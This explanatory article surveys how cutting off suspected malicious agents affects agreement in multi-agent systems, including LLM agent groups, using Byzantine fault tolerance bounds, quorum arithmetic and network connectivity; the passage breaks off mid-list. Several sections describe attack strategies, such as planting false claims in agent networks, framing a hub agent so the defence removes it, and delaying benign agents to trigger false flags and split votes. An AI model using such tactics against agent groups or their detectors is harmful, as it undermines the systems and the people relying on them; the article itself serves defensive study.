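# Does cutting off malicious agents stop benign agents from reaching agreement?

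## Agents, links and agreement

A multi-agent system is a group of programs, robots or sensors that work on a common task by sending one another messages. In many recent systems, the members are large language models. The group often has to agree on one result, such as a heading for a fleet of vehicles, a number, or an answer to a user's question. Some members may work against agreement because an attacker controls them or has planted false instructions in their memory. The usual defence is to ignore or disconnect members that look suspicious. But members also relay messages for one another, so cutting off an attacker can leave the rest of the group unable to agree.

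### Links and rounds

Researchers draw such a group as a graph, with a dot for each agent and an arrow, or link, from each agent to those it can message directly. Some links may run only one way, as when a camera broadcasts to a robot that cannot reply. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram, 2022) calls the agents that can message agent i directly its in-neighbours, and those that i can message directly its out-neighbours. When all links run both ways, both are simply called neighbours. Agents without a direct link can still influence each other over several rounds if a path of links connects them through other agents.

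Numerical agents, such as sensors comparing temperature readings, typically work by averaging. *Efficient Information Aggregation Strategies for Distributed Control and Signal Processing* (2010) traces the method to Morris DeGroot, who had in mind a committee whose members hold different probability estimates and would like to settle on one. In each round agent i replaces its value by a weighted average:

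x_i(t+1) = Σ_j a_ij · x_j(t)

Here x_j(t) is agent j's value in round t and a_ij is the weight that i gives to j. Each agent's weights add up to 1, and a_ij is zero if no link runs from j to i.

Five agents are arranged in a row, A–B–C–D–E, with two-way links between adjacent agents and starting values of 10, 20, 60, 40 and 50. In each round, every agent replaces its value with the average of its own and its neighbours' values. After one round the values are 15, 30, 40, 50 and 45, and after many rounds all five are about 36.9, even though A and E never exchange a message. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) shows that, if every agent keeps some weight on its own value, averaging leads to agreement if and only if the graph has a directed spanning tree. *Recurrent Averaging Inequalities in Multi-Agent Control and Social Dynamics Modeling* (2019) explains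 that this means at least one agent can reach all the others, directly or indirectly. If C is removed before the first round, no agent can reach all the others, so A and B settle at 15 while D and E settle at 45.

Language-model agents exchange text, but their rounds work the same way. In the formal model in *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), each agent receives the user's question and the outputs of its in-neighbours, then writes its own output. At the end of a round, the system takes a majority vote, has an agent summarise, or uses the last agent's output. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tests a simpler version in which every agent is linked to every other and the task is to settle on one number between 0 and 50. Each agent gets a short summary of the previous round, with every agent's number and part of its justification. It proposes a number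 with a few sentences of reasons, the simulator sends these to everyone, and the agent then votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds.

*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) tested how well averaging predicts the outcome when agents exchange text. In the experiment, 20 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, discussed topics such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds over networks of different density. A second model scored every message on a scale from "against" to "for". The agents usually converged, but not to the point that averaging predicts. The averaging formula got the final stance (for, neutral or against) right in 32% of cases, no better than guessing, and the model's own leanings on the topic mattered more than the starting opinions.

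The speed of agreement did follow the theory, which predicts that disagreement halves every ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|) rounds. Here λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights, and it generally shrinks as the network gains links. The predicted halving time is between six and seven rounds at λ₂ = 0.9 and one round at λ₂ = 0.5, and the measured times were close to the predicted ones. Losing links therefore slowed agreement among these agents, even though the links did not determine what they agreed on.

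### What counts as agreement

*What is Consensus?* (Nayak and Abraham, 2019) gives the standard definition of consensus. Each agent starts with an input and decides by outputting a value it cannot take back. The requirements apply only to benign agents, those that follow the protocol and that no attacker controls. *Agreement* requires that no two benign agents decide on different values. *Validity* requires that if all benign agents start with the same value, they decide on that value. *Termination* requires that every benign agent eventually decides.

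These conditions fall into two classes, safety and liveness, which Surfing Complexity's *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024) explains with traffic lights. A safety property asserts that something bad never happens, such as the north-south and east-west lights both being green. A liveness property asserts that something good eventually happens, such as a red light turning green. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the difference precise. A safety property fails at an identifiable moment, and nothing that happens later can repair the failure. A liveness property never fails at any particular moment, because the good thing might still happen. A driver at a stuck light therefore cannot tell whether it is broken or just slow. Agreement and validity are safety properties, and termination is a liveness property. The newsletter Computer Things points out that a system satisfies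 every safety property if it does nothing. A group whose defence has silenced all its members therefore satisfies agreement and validity without ever reaching a decision.

The definitions need adjusting for averaging agents, because their values approach one another without the agents ever making a final decision. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022) requires that the values of benign agents stay within an interval set by their starting values (safety) and tend to a common limit (agreement). If an attacker controls C in the row of five and makes it repeat 60 forever, plain averaging makes the other four converge to 60, so they reach agreement but violate safety by leaving their starting range of 10 to 50. No finite number of rounds can rule out a common limit, so for these agents agreement itself is a liveness property.

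Experiments on agreement have to set a deadline. Berdoz and colleagues sort their runs into valid consensus (all benign agents hold the same number, and one of them started with it), invalid consensus (the game stops without meeting those conditions) and no consensus (50 rounds pass). With no malicious agent present, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid consensus. When they added between one and four malicious agents to eight benign ones, invalid consensus stayed rare and the additional failures were mostly timeouts. Telling the larger of their two models, Qwen3-14B, that malicious agents might exist lowered valid consensus from 75.4% to 59.1% in groups that contained none. These are small models by the standards of late 2026, and the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But the results show that groups can stall without a defence, so finding out whether a defence made a group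 stall requires comparing it with the same group undefended.

### Malicious agents and how many to expect

A malicious agent may send anything, including false values and different messages to different neighbours, or nothing at all. Computer scientists often call such an agent Byzantine. Pirani and colleagues distinguish the two terms, using "malicious" for an agent that sends the same false value to all its out-neighbours and "Byzantine" for one that can send each a different value. The word "malicious" can cover both, since a defence may have to handle either kind.

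Guarantees against malicious agents assume a bound, F, and how large F may be depends on the number of agents and links. Under the *F-total* assumption, the whole network contains at most F malicious agents. Under the *F-local* assumption, no benign agent has more than F malicious agents among its in-neighbours. The two assumptions are equivalent when every agent receives messages from every other, but they differ a good deal on sparse networks. In a ring of twelve agents where every third one is malicious, each benign agent has exactly one malicious neighbour, so the F-local assumption holds with F = 1 even though four agents are malicious. *Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries* (2012) has a similar case, a small network that tolerates two malicious agents in the right positions but not in arbitrary ones.

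The ring also shows that benign agents can be cut off from each other even when the local assumption holds. Removing exactly the four malicious agents leaves the eight benign ones in four separate pairs.

### Filters, cuts and isolation

The survey *SoK* (2026) lists several defences: blocking or rewriting messages, rerouting communication and quarantining agents. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses "isolation" more broadly, to mean separating an agent from its tools and environment as well as from other agents. For agreement, the relevant facts are which messages between agents stop and for how long.

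A filter discards some of the messages that arrive in one round and leaves the links in place. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, apply a classic filter to language-model agents. A program sorts the other agents' proposals and drops the f highest and the f lowest before the model receives them. With f = 1, the proposals 3, 18, 20, 21 and 49 become 18, 20 and 21. The 3 may well have come from a benign agent, but an agent whose proposal is dropped carries no penalty into the next round, when its proposal may get through.

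A cut lasts longer. Wang and colleagues' remedy deletes every outgoing link of a flagged agent for the next round, so no other agent receives its messages, but it still receives theirs. Isolation in both directions also removes the incoming links. *SAIGuard* (2026), for example, removes the flagged agent and its links. The two are not always clearly distinguished in the literature. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls its method "bidirectional edge pruning", but its formula keeps every link from an unflagged sender, so it cuts only the flagged agents' outgoing links.

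If the flagged agent is malicious, the benign agents receive nothing from it whether the cut is outgoing only or in both directions. The direction matters when a detector flags a benign agent as malicious. Suppose this happens to C in the row of five at the start, with C benign and holding 60. Both kinds of removal leave A and B at 15 and D and E at 45. After an outgoing cut, C still receives the values of B and D and drifts to 30. After isolation in both directions, it stays at 60.

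### Three kinds of harm

After a defence has acted, the remaining benign agents may be unable to reach one another, directly or through other benign agents. They may also fail to decide. Either failure can occur without the other, and even when neither occurs, the decision may be a poor one.

Isolating agents harms reachability when it creates fragments. A fragment is a set of benign agents that no longer receives anything from the other benign agents, like A and B once C has gone. A wrongly isolated agent is a fragment of one. The group can still agree when there is a single fragment, because if the other agents still receive its messages, averaging moves them to its value. If there are two separate fragments, neither can learn the other's value, so they can agree only by chance. If each then decides by itself, the group may end with two conflicting decisions, which is a failure of safety.

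Agents can fail to reach a decision even when their network is still fully connected. Under the stopping rule of Berdoz and colleagues, a group of nine needs six votes to stop. If a defence silences four members and the rule still counts nine, the other five can exchange every message, settle on the same number and all vote to stop, but they can never reach six votes. *SoK* treats loss of availability as a separate risk from slowness or lower accuracy, and describes the systematic evidence on it as limited.

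The remaining harm is easy to miss because the group does agree and does finish. It just answers worse, for want of information that the lost links would have carried. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, work this out for an agent that takes one majority vote over its own answer and those of its d neighbours, with ties broken at random. Each of the m = d + 1 answers is correct with the same probability p > 1/2, independently of the others, and the vote is correct with probability

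Pr[Bin(m, p) > m/2] + ½ · Pr[Bin(m, p) = m/2],

where Bin(m, p) is the number of correct answers among the m. For p = 0.65, an agent with four neighbours is right 76.5% of the time, one with two neighbours 71.8%, and one with none 65%. The decline goes in steps. Falling from four neighbours to three costs the full 4.7 points, and falling from three to two costs nothing, because an even number of answers does no better than the odd number below it. Agents that run on the same model tend to share mistakes, so real losses are probably smaller than these.

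Links also carry errors, which is the reason for cutting them. Niu and colleagues planted a false claim in groups of six agents running on grok-4.3. On average, 0.67 neighbours adopted it directly from the first agent when each agent had two neighbours, and 1.67 did when each had five. In their mathematical model, agents can need more neighbours to be accurate than they can have without letting errors spread. Reaching 90% accuracy with p = 0.65 takes at least 16 neighbours per agent. If every added link adds the same exposure (0.12 in their illustration) and an exposed agent adopts the claim one time in three, a new error dies out if each agent has fewer than 25 neighbours. If an exposed agent adopts the claim two times in three, the limit falls to 12.5, and no number of neighbours satisfies both conditions. This conflict depends on the communication budget, because adding links does not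 change whether a new error begins to multiply when each sender divides a fixed amount of communication among its recipients.

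## How many links agreement needs when some agents are malicious

Whether a group can afford to remove an agent depends on how many links it has to spare. Computer scientists worked out the minimum in the early 1980s for *exact agreement*, in which all benign agents must end up with the same value whatever the malicious ones do. Suppose that n agents exchange messages over two-way links, that every message arrives within a known time (a *synchronous* network), and that at most f of the agents, anywhere in the network, are malicious. Without digital signatures, exact agreement is possible if and only if

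n ≥ 3f + 1 and κ ≥ 2f + 1.

The vertex connectivity of a network, κ (kappa), is the smallest number of agents whose removal disconnects it. Tolerating one malicious agent requires at least four agents and a connectivity of at least three, and tolerating two requires at least seven agents and a connectivity of at least five. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, proved the minimum number of agents for groups in which every agent has a link to every other. Dolev (1982), in *The Byzantine generals strike again*, added the minimum connectivity for networks with missing links. In a fully linked group of n agents, removing agents never disconnects the ones that remain, so κ is defined as n − 1 and only the minimum number of agents matters.

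The proofs concern a smaller task, in which one agent sends its value to all the others. The benign receivers must all record the same value, and if the sender is benign, that must be the value it sent. If every agent sends its value this way, all benign agents end up with the same list of values and can apply the same rule to it, such as taking the majority.

### Why three agents cannot handle one attacker

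Pease and colleagues proved that two benign agents cannot always outvote a malicious one. Researchers had generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one faulty one. To see why they can't, suppose three agents A, B and C are all linked to one another, and C sends a value that is either 1 or 2.

- Suppose C is benign and sends 1, while B is malicious and tells A that C sent 2. A has to record 1, because C is benign.
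- Suppose C is benign and sends 2, while A is malicious and tells B that C sent 1. B has to record 2.
- Suppose C is malicious and sends 1 to A and 2 to B, and A and B truthfully tell each other what they received. A now holds a 1 from C and a report of 2 from B, exactly as it did when B was lying, so it records 1. B holds exactly what it held when A was lying, so it records 2.

In the last case, two benign agents have recorded different values. More rounds of messages do not help, because C can keep sending A the messages that a benign agent with the value 1 would send, and B the messages that a benign agent with the value 2 would send. Pease and colleagues proved that the task stays impossible even with unlimited rounds.

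Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, extended the argument to larger groups. Suppose a protocol let six agents reach agreement when two of them were malicious. Three agents could then run it by each playing two of the six. If one of the three were malicious, it would control only two of the six, so the three would still reach agreement, which is impossible. The same construction rules out such a protocol for any group of n agents with f malicious ones when n ≤ 3f, because three agents can divide the group so that each plays at most f members.

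Approximate agreement does not lower the requirement either. Lamport and colleagues considered generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of one another. If three generals could do this with one traitor among them, they could also reach exact agreement, which is impossible. The commander would send 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat", and the lieutenants could agree on the order after one more exchange between them. In general, approximate agreement still takes at least 3f + 1 generals to tolerate f traitors.

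Adding a fourth agent resolves the deadlock. Each of the three receivers takes the majority of the value it got directly and the values the other two report. If the sender is malicious and sends 1, 1 and 2, all three receivers have the same three values and record 1. If one receiver is malicious, the other two each still have two correct values out of three. For larger f, the protocol of Pease and colleagues takes f + 1 rounds, in which agents also relay what others have reported to them.

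### Why messages need 2f + 1 separate routes

When links are missing, agents have to relay messages, and a malicious relay can alter them. The network's connectivity, κ, is the right measure of this danger because any two agents are connected by at least κ routes that have no intermediate agent in common. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) states this result, known as Menger's theorem.

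With 2f + 1 such routes, an agent can send one copy of its message along each. Each malicious agent can sit on only one route, so at most f copies arrive altered and at least f + 1 arrive intact. The receiver accepts a value once it arrives along f + 1 separate routes, because f attackers can forge it on at most f.

An attacker could forge many copies of a message and make them appear to have come by different routes. Dolev (1981), in *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment*, prevents this by having each relay add the name of the neighbour that sent it the message. Every copy that a malicious agent has handled then carries the name of at least one malicious agent, so f attackers cannot produce more than f copies that look independent. The method works even if no agent has a map of the network, as long as each knows who the members are and how many may be malicious. This helps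 a group that removes members, because each removal changes the map. Agents that only average what their neighbours send, without relaying messages, need the network to have a stronger property, r-robustness.

With fewer routes, a receiver can get conflicting values and have no way to tell which is correct. Dolev's example is a ring of four agents, with x and y opposite each other and u and w between them. Four agents are enough for one attacker, but κ is only 2. Suppose x sends 1, u relays it faithfully, and w is malicious and passes on 2. Then y receives 1 through u and 2 through w, and should record 1. Now suppose x sends 2, w relays it faithfully, and u is malicious and passes on 1. Then y receives the same messages as before, but should record 2. Dolev points out that knowing the attacker is either u or w would not help the agents.

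The ring example generalizes to every network with κ ≤ 2f. Removing some set of κ agents splits such a network into two parts. We can divide that set into two groups of at most f agents each, which correspond to u and w. An attacker that controls either group puts the two parts in the same position as x and y.

Lamport and colleagues had already given a protocol for networks with missing links, but it needed about 3f separate routes. Dolev reduced this to 2f + 1, which is the minimum by the ring argument.

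### What digital signatures change

A digital signature is a piece of data that only the sender can produce and anyone can check. A malicious relay can still withhold a signed message, but it cannot alter one without the receiver noticing. In the triangle, A and B forward what C signed to each other, so each sees that C signed both 1 and 2, and both fall back on the same default. In the ring, y needs only one benign route to get the true value from x.

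*Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs with Message Authentication* (Vaidya and Tseng, 2026) lists the conditions for agreement over two-way links. In an asynchronous network, where messages may take arbitrarily long to arrive, the agents' values only have to come within a chosen distance of one another, because no deterministic protocol can guarantee exact agreement there.

| What up to f faulty agents can do | Synchronous network | Asynchronous network |
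|---|---|---|
| Stop working | n > f and κ > f | n > 2f and κ > f |
| Anything, without signatures | n > 3f and κ > 2f | n > 3f and κ > 2f |
| Anything, with signatures | n > 2f and κ > f | n > 3f and κ > f |

When the task is only to pass on one sender's value, Lamport and colleagues' signed protocol tolerates any number of malicious agents, as long as the benign agents can reach one another without going through a malicious one. Agreement on a joint decision also requires a benign majority (n > 2f), because a malicious agent can sign a false value of its own, and a valid signature doesn't prove that the value is true.

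Signatures may help groups of language models less than this suggests. A signature protects an exact copy of a message, but agents may read their neighbours' messages and write new ones instead of forwarding the originals, as in the model of Wang and colleagues. Unless agents send the signed originals with the new text, a receiver cannot tell a faithful paraphrase from a distorted one, so it is safer to plan around the requirement for unsigned messages.

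### What each removal costs

In Dolev's ring, the effect of removing an agent depends on which relay the group cuts off. If it cuts off the malicious relay, the other three agents form a benign chain and y receives the true value, which no protocol could have guaranteed before. If it cuts off the benign relay, everything y hears from x passes through the malicious one. If it cuts off both to be safe, x and y cannot communicate.

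For larger networks, the effect follows from the two conditions. Deleting q agents lowers κ by at most q. If fewer than κ − q further deletions could split what is left, then those agents and the original q together would number fewer than κ and would split the original network, which contradicts the definition of κ. The remaining group therefore has n − q agents and a connectivity of at least κ − q. If it still contains u undetected attackers, exact agreement among its benign members remains possible whenever

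κ ≥ q + 2u + 1 and n ≥ q + 3u + 1.

An attacker uses up two units of connectivity if it stays in the group and one if the group removes it. A false flag, which removes a benign agent, uses up one unit and gains nothing. Suppose that there are f attackers, and that a detector removes r of them along with w benign agents. Substituting q = r + w and u = f − r gives

κ ≥ 2f + 1 − r + w and n ≥ 3f + 1 − 2r + w.

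Removing one attacker makes up for wrongly removing one benign agent under the connectivity requirement, and two under the group-size requirement. A network that started with just enough connectivity therefore keeps its guarantee of agreement if its detector removes at least as many attackers as benign agents, so up to half of the removals can be mistakes. If more than half are mistakes, the group may have been better off without the detector.

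With two malicious agents, a network needs κ ≥ 5 and n ≥ 7 to reach agreement, so a network of nine agents with κ = 5 has exactly the minimum connectivity.

| Agents removed | κ needed (the network has 5) | n needed (the network has 9) | Agreement still assured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 7 | Yes |
| Both attackers | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| One attacker and one benign agent | 5 | 6 | Yes |
| Two benign agents | 7 | 9 | No |

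After the two false flags, the group still has enough members, since seven agents can tolerate two attackers, but it may have too few routes for messages. Suppose agent A had exactly five neighbours and the group removed two benign ones. Two of A's three remaining neighbours may be the attackers. With f = 2, A should wait for three matching copies of any message from an agent it has no direct link to. If the attackers withhold their copies, A waits forever, which is a failure of liveness. If A accepts two matching copies instead, the attackers can forge a message together, which is a failure of safety.

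Removing the two attackers does not cause this problem, even if the agents never learn that the flags were correct. The seven remaining benign agents still have at least three separate routes between any two of them, so three intact copies still arrive. Cutting off an attacker has the same effect on the protocol as the attacker going silent, which the protocol has to tolerate anyway.

These conditions are sufficient for agreement after a removal but not always necessary, because connectivity often falls by less than the number of agents removed. Nine fully linked agents have κ = 8. If they lose two benign members, the remaining seven have κ = 6 and can still tolerate two attackers. The conditions also concern the worst attack and the best protocol. Anand and Pappas found that language-model agents guided only by their prompts often failed to agree even with n well above 3f + 1, because the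 conditions guarantee only that a working protocol exists, not that the models will follow it.

Research on networks where some faulty agents lie and others only fall silent supports the same two-to-one ratio. *A Note on Consensus on Dual Failure Modes* (Siu, Chin and Yang, 1996) confirms that agreement with m lying and b silent agents requires connectivity κ > 2m + b, so each liar raises the required connectivity by two and each silent agent raises it by one.

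They found a counterexample to the matching condition on group size, n > 3m + b, where n is the number of agents, m the number of liars and b the number of silent agents. Earlier researchers had proposed this condition for an algorithm that isn't given the number of liars in advance. In the counterexample, seven fully linked agents include one liar and three silent agents. The condition holds, as 7 > 6, but the algorithm fails. It runs three rounds, enough for two liars, and with three agents silent, each benign receiver can check the other's report only against the liar's. This produces a tie, and the true value is not chosen.

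A group that announces its removals avoids this problem. If everyone knows that the three silent agents have been removed, the other four can start again as a group of four with one attacker, which is just large enough to tolerate one. The condition n ≥ q + 3u + 1 therefore assumes that the remaining agents agree on who has been removed. If each agent keeps its own list of suspects, the agents have no common group to restart.

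Signatures change the accounts considerably. The same substitution gives

κ ≥ f + 1 + w and n ≥ 2f + 1 − r + w.

The condition on κ no longer depends on r, the number of attackers removed. With signatures, an attacker uses up one unit of connectivity whether it stays or is removed, so removing it gains no connectivity. Each benign agent wrongly removed still uses up a unit. The nine agents with κ = 5 could now wrongly remove two benign members and keep their guarantee, because they would need only κ ≥ 5 and n ≥ 7. But a group that signs its messages and has enough members has little reason to cut anyone off just to reach agreement. It may still want to stop an attacker from persuading other agents, which signatures don't prevent.

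Cutting a single link can reduce the number of further faults a protocol tolerates by as much as losing a whole agent. Lamport and colleagues note that their protocol without signatures cannot distinguish a failed link from the failure of one of the two agents it joins. Several failed links at the same agent still count as one failure. With signatures, a failed link only lowers the connectivity of the network.

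### How the shape of the network matters

The conditions so far allow for the worst choice of agents to remove. The effect of wrongly flagging a particular agent depends on where it sits in the network. Suppose a group of eight contains no attackers and a detector wrongly isolates one member. The other seven form 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs, and some of these pairs may no longer have any route between them.

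| Network of eight | κ before | Agent isolated | Pairs cut off, of 21 | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | The fourth | 12 | Fragments of three and four |
| Star | 1 | The centre | 21 | Seven single agents |
| Ring | 2 | Any | 0 | A chain of seven |
| Fully linked | 7 | Any | 0 | A fully linked group of seven |

In the chain, the three agents on one side lose contact with the four on the other, which breaks 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. In the star, all the remaining agents lose contact with each other because they were linked only to the centre. A system in which one coordinator relays all messages is a star. Fully linked groups, such as the one Berdoz and colleagues tested, cannot fragment in this way however many members they lose.

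The remaining agents in the ring can all still reach each other, but they now form a chain with κ = 1, so a second false flag anywhere except at the ends would split it. With signatures, the ring of eight agents could tolerate one attacker, but the chain of seven can tolerate none. The greatest distance between two agents has also grown from four links to six. Lamport and colleagues' protocols may need message paths of up to f + d links, where d is the greatest distance between two benign agents when messages travel only through other benign agents.

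Chains and stars have the same connectivity, but random mistakes disconnect more pairs of agents in a chain on average. If the detector is equally likely to flag any of the eight agents, the chain loses 7 pairs on average. Removing an agent at the end disconnects no pairs, while removing the next one in disconnects 6, the third 10 and the fourth 12. The star loses only 2.6 pairs on average, because removing any of its seven outer agents disconnects no others.

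Pirani and colleagues distinguish between faults and attacks for networks in general. A random fault rarely hits the one agent whose loss would split a network, but an attacker that knows the layout can target that agent, and networks with a few highly connected hubs break into pieces when those hubs are lost. A defence that removes suspects gives the attacker another way to do this. Instead of taking over the hub, it can try to make the hub look malicious so that the group removes it. In a star, one successful attempt disconnects all the remaining agents from each other.

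### Cutting only the outgoing links

Cutting an agent's outgoing links affects the other seven agents in the same way as isolating it fully. An agent that cannot send messages cannot relay them, so the chain still loses 12 pairs and the star 21, and a false flag still lowers connectivity by one.

Vaidya and Tseng's conditions for one-way links use the *reach set* of an agent, which contains the agent itself and all those whose messages can get to it. Agreement without attackers requires the reach sets of any two agents to overlap. In the chain, the flagged fourth agent's reach set still contains all eight agents after it loses its outgoing links, but it can no longer pass messages from one side to the other. The third agent's reach set therefore contains only the first three agents, and the fifth agent's contains only the last four. These two sets don't overlap, so the chain fails the condition.

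In the ring and the fully linked group, the other seven agents can still agree, and the flagged agent can follow their decision. If no attackers remain, it needs only one incoming link. If up to f attackers remain and messages are unsigned, it needs at least 2f + 1 incoming links. With only 2f, half of its neighbours could report one decision and half another, and it could not tell which half was lying. With 2f + 1, it can safely adopt any decision that f + 1 of them report. If messages are signed, it needs f + 1 incoming links, so that at least one comes from a benign agent.

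If a benign agent is flagged by mistake, cutting only its outgoing links does much less harm than isolating it fully. The group loses the agent's value and can no longer use it as a relay, but the agent can still reach the same decision as the group. If the flag is correct, however, the attacker still receives every message and can follow what the group is planning.

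## How missing agents stall a vote or split it

Many protocols, like the stopping rule of Berdoz and colleagues, wait for a fixed number of matching votes, called a *quorum*. An isolated agent's vote never reaches the others, whether the defence cut only its outgoing links or all of them. Each benign agent isolated by mistake therefore leaves fewer votes to fill the quorum.

### How large a quorum has to be

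Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, designed such a protocol for computers that keep copies of the same service and must carry out requests in the same order. The group has 3f + 1 members, where f is, as before, the largest number of malicious agents it must tolerate. One agent, the primary, proposes the next request, and the others tell everyone which proposal they received. An agent that has the proposal and 2f matching reports sends out a vote to commit. It carries out the request once it has 2f + 1 matching votes, including its own.

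These numbers follow from two requirements on the quorum size q in a group of n. All f malicious agents may refuse to vote, so the benign agents must be able to fill the quorum alone, which means q ≤ n − f. Malicious agents may also vote for two conflicting proposals, while a benign agent votes for only one. Any two quorums share at least 2q − n agents. If at least one of them is benign, two conflicting proposals cannot both reach a quorum, so the group needs 2q − n ≥ f + 1. Both requirements can be met only if n ≥ 3f + 1.

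With seven agents and f = 2, the quorum has to be exactly five. Any two sets of five share at least three agents, and at most two of those are malicious. In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002), Castro and Liskov tested a file system built this way with four and with seven copies. It ran between 2% faster and 24% slower than ordinary file systems without copies, so voting need not slow a system much.

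### One benign vote too few

Suppose a group has five benign agents, B1 to B5, and two attackers, M1 and M2, with a quorum of five votes. If a defence isolates B5 by mistake, the attackers can vote normally until a decision matters and then fall silent. Only four votes remain, so the group decides nothing. The group can tolerate two missing votes, but isolating B5 adds a third. If the defence had isolated M1 and M2 instead, the five benign agents could have filled the quorum on their own.

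Lowering the quorum to four would let the group reach decisions again, but voting would no longer be safe. M1 and M2 could vote with B1 and B2 for one proposal and with B3 and B4 for another, and both would pass.

Removing B5 from the member list doesn't help either. Six agents can tolerate only one attacker, and this group contains two. If the six keep a quorum of five, the four benign votes are not enough. If they lower it to four, the attackers can again get two conflicting proposals approved.

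In other cases, the outcome depends on which agents the group removes. In the table below, the group recalculates f as the largest whole number for which n ≥ 3f + 1, then waits for n − f votes.

| Struck from the seven | Members left | Quorum | Benign votes | What the remaining attackers can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7 | 5 | 5 | Neither stall nor split the vote |
| One benign agent | 6 | 5 | 4 | Stall it |
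| Two benign agents | 5 | 4 | 3 | Stall it |
| Three benign agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | Stall it or split it |
| One attacker and one benign agent | 5 | 4 | 4 | Neither |
| One attacker and two benign agents | 4 | 3 | 3 | Neither |
| Both attackers | 5 | 4 | 5 | No attackers remain |

After three false flags, M1 and M2 need only one benign vote to pass each of two conflicting proposals. So a group that keeps shrinking its quorum to escape a stall can end up with contradictory decisions.

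### When the group splits in two

Now suppose that the seven agents split into a group of four and a group of three, and can exchange messages only within their own group. A defence can cause this by isolating a relay, as in the chain of eight agents that broke into fragments of three and four. If the quorum stays at five, neither group can decide. If each group assumes that the missing agents are gone and recalculates the quorum, both groups need three votes. Both can then decide, and they may decide differently even if all seven agents are benign.

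The choice between stalling and contradiction is an instance of the CAP theorem (consistency, availability and partition tolerance), which Eric Brewer proposed in 2000. Gilbert and Lynch, in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* (2012), explain the proof with a service that stores one value on several servers. Suppose server p1 has lost contact with the rest, and a client asks server p2 for the value. Another client may have just written either v1 or v2 at p1, and p2 cannot find out which. It can answer and risk being wrong, or wait forever. Agreement is harder than storing a value, so Gilbert and Lynch conclude that no protocol can guarantee agreement in a network that may split.

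*A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) points out that a system that must stay consistent may have to delay its work until the two sides of a split regain contact. Waiting is reasonable if a broken cable caused the split, because someone will probably repair it. But if a defence caused the split by cutting links, the system has to wait until somebody restores them.

### Slow agents look like dead ones

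A long delay can do as much harm as a split. In the storage example, p2 cannot tell a lost message from a late one, so it faces the same choice even if every message eventually arrives.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no protocol can guarantee that a group of deterministic agents ever decides if even one of them may stop working without notice and messages can be delayed without limit. This holds even when there are no attackers and the network delivers every message correctly. They called a state of the group *bivalent* if the group could still reach either of two decisions, 0 or 1.

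1. Some starting state is bivalent. Otherwise, some starting states would lead only to 0 and others only to 1. By changing one agent's input at a time, one could find two that differ in a single input but lead to different decisions. If that agent never takes a step, the others cannot tell the two states apart, so they must decide the same way in both, which is a contradiction.
2. From any bivalent state, the network can deliver any given waiting message, perhaps after some others, and leave the group in a bivalent state. Otherwise, there would be two states one step apart in which delivering that message to an agent p fixes the decision at 0 in one and at 1 in the other. If another agent took the step between them, the order of the two events would make no difference, so the decisions could not differ. If p took it, only p would know. The others must be able to decide without p, in case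 it has stopped. But p may only be slow, and its delayed steps could still fix either decision, so the others cannot safely have chosen.
3. The network can repeat this forever, delivering the oldest messages in turn. Every message arrives and no agent fails, but the group never decides.

The theorem rules out a guaranteed decision, but it does not mean that groups will usually stall. Fischer and colleagues note that one can avoid this limit by assuming more about delays or by requiring a decision only with probability 1. They also gave a protocol that guarantees a decision if a majority of agents are working at the start and none stops later. With seven agents, each working agent waits for messages from three others, reports whom it heard from, and then waits for reports from everyone named in the reports it receives. From these reports, all the working agents identify the same set of at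 least four agents and use that set's inputs to decide. A group that isolates suspects between votes therefore has an easier problem than one that isolates them during a vote, at least if the remaining members do not lie.

### Why a strict timeout creates false flags

In practice, agents set a time limit for replies. The simplest rule is to treat any agent whose message arrives late as faulty. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) rejects this rule because, if the limit is too short, the group may soon regard all its members as faulty.

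Even a fairly generous time limit produces false flags if the group uses it often. Suppose each benign agent misses the deadline in 1% of rounds, independently of the others. Over 50 rounds, the chance that at least one of the five benign agents is late is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%. If a single late message leads to permanent isolation, that is also the chance that the group loses a benign member. The damage is much smaller if a late message is only left out of that round. With both attackers silent, about 5% of rounds then fail to reach the quorum of five, and the agents can try again.

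An attacker can also cause false flags on purpose. Castro and Liskov describe this weakness in two earlier systems, Rampart and SecureRing, which relied on known limits on delay. An attacker could slow down benign computers, or the messages between them, until the group excluded them as faulty. They consider this generally easier than taking control of a benign computer. In the example of seven agents, delaying three benign ones would let two attackers split the vote.

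Their own protocol does not need to identify who is at fault, because agents proceed as soon as they receive 2f + 1 matching votes. If the primary appears to have failed, the agents replace it, but it remains a member and keeps its vote. A wrong suspicion therefore delays the group without reducing the number of agents that can vote.

Dwork and colleagues showed what such a protocol can guarantee under *partial synchrony*. Either a limit on delays exists but the agents don't know it, or they know the limit but it holds only from some unknown moment onward. Their protocols never violate safety, however long messages take, and they reach a decision once the network is stable. With signatures, the protocol works as follows:

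- The agents take turns to lead. A leader may propose a value only if n − f agents have reported that they would accept it.
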